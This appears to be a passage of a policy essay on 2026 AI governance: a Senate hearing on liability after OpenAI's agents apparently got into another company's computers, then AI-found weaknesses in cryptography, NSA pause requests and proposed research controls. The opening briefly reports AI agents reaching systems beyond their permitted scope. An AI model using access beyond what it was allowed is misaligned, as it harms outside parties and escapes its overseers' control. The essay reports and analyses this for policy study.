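Much of the hearing was about who should pay for damage. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

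Congress did not turn this attention into law that autumn. Senator John Kennedy, who wanted a "kill switch" controlled by companies, thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the November elections and unlikely in the weeks after (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). By September 29, the main bipartisan talks had stopped (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

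The White House chose voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies agreed in September to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident may have led to the agreement, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

The incident met only some of Chatham House's conditions. The problem was fairly clear and respected specialists explained it, but the known victim was an American company, and no institution had clear authority over how OpenAI tested its own models. Senators quickly began to discuss China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's objection would have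 been harder to make if the same thing had happened in both countries.

It is too early to call the incident a failure, since even the Oil Pollution Act took well over a year to pass.

The incident gave no reason to limit papers, however, because the danger came from agents that OpenAI was running on its own computers. The proposals dealt with models, security and liability instead. People who made demands about publication wanted more of it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from within the industry, and OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published in August. Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further and require companies to disclose security incidents. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes Hawley's letter to OpenAI, in which he wrote that Americans "deserve to know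 the details of what went on".

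## Do the cryptography findings of 2026 meet that test?

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that should take an attacker too long to solve to be practical. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found that some of this protection was weaker than people had believed, and they told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American systems, asked them to pause such research and began to consider rules on who may do it.

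The cryptography findings meet more of the test than GPT-2, the toxic molecules or the uplift studies do. But by December 7, 2026, they had not led to a binding rule on publication. Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding their results after consulting the government, and no official had announced a decision on the NSA's proposals.

### From private reports to a public warning

Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum standards. Several of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations were already slowly moving to the new standards when AI models began to find problems with the old methods.

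The account of the early events comes from anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private talks between AI companies and the Trump administration. The dates of the pauses come mainly from a Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the government that they are making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
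| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops, and OpenAI pauses too |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes papers on lattice cryptography |
| December 2 | The NSA urges the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum standards at once, and eight technology companies support it |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
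| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on research |

The accounts differ on how many companies paused and when the NSA approached them. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei thought this was unclear. The New York Times report, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, covers only two companies and dates the request to weeks before the warning. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates the order to the week of the warning, which is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that Anthropic stopped in October.

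The NSA also published two statements on the same day that gave different impressions of the danger. In one, it said that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, issued jointly with the White House cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, since an attack that is too expensive today may become affordable in a few years, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how worried to be.

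### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

In July, before the alarm, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its AI model Claude Mythos had found (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). One was against HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

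Anthropic handled the lattice papers more cautiously. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic showed the findings privately to several cryptographers in November. When Anthropic published them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of respected specialists, published an assessment. It found that the proposed attack would take more computation than attacks already known against the main post-quantum standards. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, came to a similar view. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) *states* that the attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale and applies only to certain structured lattices.

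If Reuters' dates are right, Anthropic published these papers more than a month into its research pause. The pause evidently allowed it to publish finished work, at least when that work did not threaten any system in use.

The findings that worried the government are unrelated to the lattice papers. Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) describes them only in outline. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A rival could presumably use the dates to estimate how capable a model it would need to find the same weaknesses.

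Within days, outsiders were guessing at the missing details. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers often use this word for any attack that beats the promised level of security, even an impractical one. Faisal reports that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken.

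None of these guesses has official confirmation, but Valsorda's method shows why it is hard to tell defenders what to replace without giving attackers some idea of where to look. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Attackers would still have to work out how to break these methods themselves, which may be the difficult part.

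### What the NSA has proposed

Reuters describes three proposals. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking. The New York Times reports that the NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine future research to a small team that works closely with the agency.

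The limits on commercial users are a control on products, much like the filters that stop chatbots from answering questions about weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening such safeguards on both their internal models and the ones they sell.

A clearance rule would control who may do the research. It could also affect papers, because people who hold clearances normally have to let the government review what they write about classified work. The government typically requires clearances for work on its own sensitive projects. Geo News notes that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

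The first look resembles prepublication review, but it does not by itself let the agency block a result. To stop publication, the agency would need either a further power, such as the power to classify the result, or an author willing to comply.

The legal form of the proposed rules is unknown, and so is who would enforce them. The NSA has shown them to the companies, but Reuters could not establish how widely they would apply. A rule limited to three companies under contract with the government would not affect universities, but one covering all "AI-powered cryptography research" could apply to a graduate student with a chatbot subscription. Nobody has said publicly what would count as a significant finding, or what would happen to someone who published one without permission.

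On December 7 Castro was still describing the restrictions as under consideration.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography research

The NSA faced this problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish strong cryptography, until then largely a government speciality. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. One member dissented, the computer scientist George Davida, whose patent application on encryption the government had briefly made secret in 1978. The review carried no penalty, so it was not a binding norm.

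In the 1990s the government relied on export controls, which treated strong encryption software as a weapon. It investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

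These fights were mostly about preventing other people from getting strong encryption, while the 2026 proposals concern knowledge of how to break it. The government has a better argument this time, since publishing a working attack could make American banks and hospitals vulnerable. But the constitutional difficulty is much the same, because an attack on an algorithm is also an idea that people can write down.

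Castro cites two other episodes to show why researchers want to keep looking for flaws and why they distrust the agency. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in 2013 that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, NIST withdrew the algorithm.

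The most recent attempt at concealment came from a private company. In March 2026 Google announced that a quantum computer could break one form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, experts had expected the attack to need at least 20 times as many. The best machine as of July had just under 100. Google thought its algorithm was too risky to publish, so it released a zero-knowledge proof instead, a way to convince others that one has a solution without revealing it. The checker sets repeated challenges that someone without the solution would almost certainly fail.

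Keegan Ryan and colleagues soon showed that Google's proof system would also accept false claims. They used it to "prove" that an attack could work without a kind of logical operation that it in fact requires. Google corrected the flaw in April. The algorithm itself stayed secret for only a few days, according to Bischoff. Google had announced that a much more efficient attack existed and how large a machine it needed, which gave anyone who might look for it a lot of information.

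Zero-knowledge proofs could still be useful for the newer findings, because they would let Anthropic or OpenAI convince independent cryptographers that a weakness is real without revealing the method. They would not solve the problem Google ran into, since a convincing proof gives other people more reason to look for the method.

### Should the government control this research?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks it should. On a podcast released on December 6, he called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at greater length. He also explained that developers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may work on older algorithms too. The risk to older algorithms is a reason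 for oversight, but a long pause would also delay their replacements.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If the companies pause their research, there will be no new discoveries to steal. Mowshowitz accepts this argument and supports the government's right to decide, but he points out that a thief who took a model's weights could do the research without the companies' notes. He thinks a pause would gain between a few months and two years. It would also mean the government learns less about what will break and when.

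Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, a distinction that much of the debate lacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, when both had reportedly paused their own research. Reuters took the statement as a hint of tension with the government.

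Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's plan to fail because foreign companies would carry on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Estimates of the American lead vary. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back almost two months. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, and Mowshowitz himself guesses nearer 12. These are mostly estimates of general ability, and a company that concentrated on cryptography might take less time. Even with a 12-month lead, a pause makes sense only to gain time for replacing the old algorithms.

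A clearance requirement would also cause trouble inside the American companies. They employ cryptographers from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve the work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign researchers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Those researchers could take what they know to an employer abroad, which would help the rivals the rule is meant to hold back.

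Soghoian also doubts that the NSA would use a first look mainly for defence. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," he said of the agency in remarks that Wheatley repeats. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, though there is no public evidence that it did. If it had known and kept quiet, organisations would have lost years they could have used to replace the old algorithms without rushing.

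By December 4, NIST had issued only one statement, and it named no algorithms for people to replace. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep silent, and he fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, replied that people were reading too much into the warning, which he considered a long-term priority, not an emergency. Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the experts, and observes that the announcement of the review panel, which was meant to provide measured guidance, added to the speculation.

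Defenders need to know which algorithms to replace first and how soon, especially in equipment whose built-in security is hard to update after purchase. They do not need the method of attack, so withholding the methods looks right while the old algorithms are still in use. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker, because the NSA's guidance has already let experts make informed guesses about them, and an operator with a limited budget may not know which guess to act on.

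### Applying the conditions

The findings are not quite a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because officials knew about them for months before the public did. That gave them time to prepare their account, although the result was still confusing.

Officials and the companies involved seem to understand the problem, but the public knows only that something is wrong with some cryptography in use. No one has reported an attack, and the most visible damage so far has come from the alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

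Banks and governments around the world use the same algorithms, so breaking those algorithms would expose many countries at once. But each government has a reason to keep its own researchers working, because a country that knows how to break the algorithms can read other countries' secrets until they switch to new ones.

Expertise and institutions are stronger than in any of the earlier episodes. The NSA employs many mathematicians, NIST sets standards that much of the world follows, and independent cryptographers assessed the lattice papers in time for their release. Trust is the weak point, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, according to Soghoian. The independent experts also cannot vouch for findings they are not allowed to discuss.

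The cryptography findings meet the test's conditions on publication unusually well. Nobody has traced any harm to a paper, but publishing a practical attack would itself create the danger, as would publishing the hypothetical method for finding submarines.

For now, only a few people have the knowledge, including some at the two companies, some in parts of the US government and some outsiders. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Prince as saying that Cloudflare could not yet give all the details, and also quotes a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so unless both were lucky, a third will probably do the same before long.

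To enforce a limit, the US government can put a great deal of pressure on a handful of American companies. It had already made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The government has less power over universities, because the Constitution protects speech and export controls exempt published research, and it has no power over a laboratory in Beijing.

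Draft proposals also exist, unlike in any earlier episode. The NSA's proposals seem to cover who may do the research and who sees the results first. It is not public whether they also specify what an author must leave out and what would be lost by omitting it. The switch to post-quantum standards was the more complete ready-made solution, and in June President Trump had ordered the government to speed it up. Once enough systems have switched, the main reason for secrecy will fade, although old messages that somebody has already collected will stay readable.

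### How this case differs from the earlier episodes

Experts can check a mathematical attack without hurting anyone, which is the most useful difference from the earlier cases. Somebody would have had to make MegaSyn's molecules to find out whether they were deadly, but a cryptographer can follow a proof or run an attack on a small test version of a cipher. Officials who had seen the cryptography findings therefore did not have to wait, as they would with the uplift studies, for specialists to settle whether the findings were real.

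The government also acted before the public argument began. OpenAI itself decided to withhold most of GPT-2, and "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery", the toxic-molecule paper, appeared with cuts that its authors had mostly chosen themselves. In 2026 a security agency with a direct interest in the subject asked companies to stop work, and they reportedly did. This went further than a publication rule in one respect, because it limited what the researchers could discover.

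Because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to withhold their methods, no court has had to decide whether an agency could compel them to. A professor who found the same weakness with an open-weight model and wanted to publish it would be a harder case. Nothing the government had announced by December 7 would require the professor to ask before publishing.
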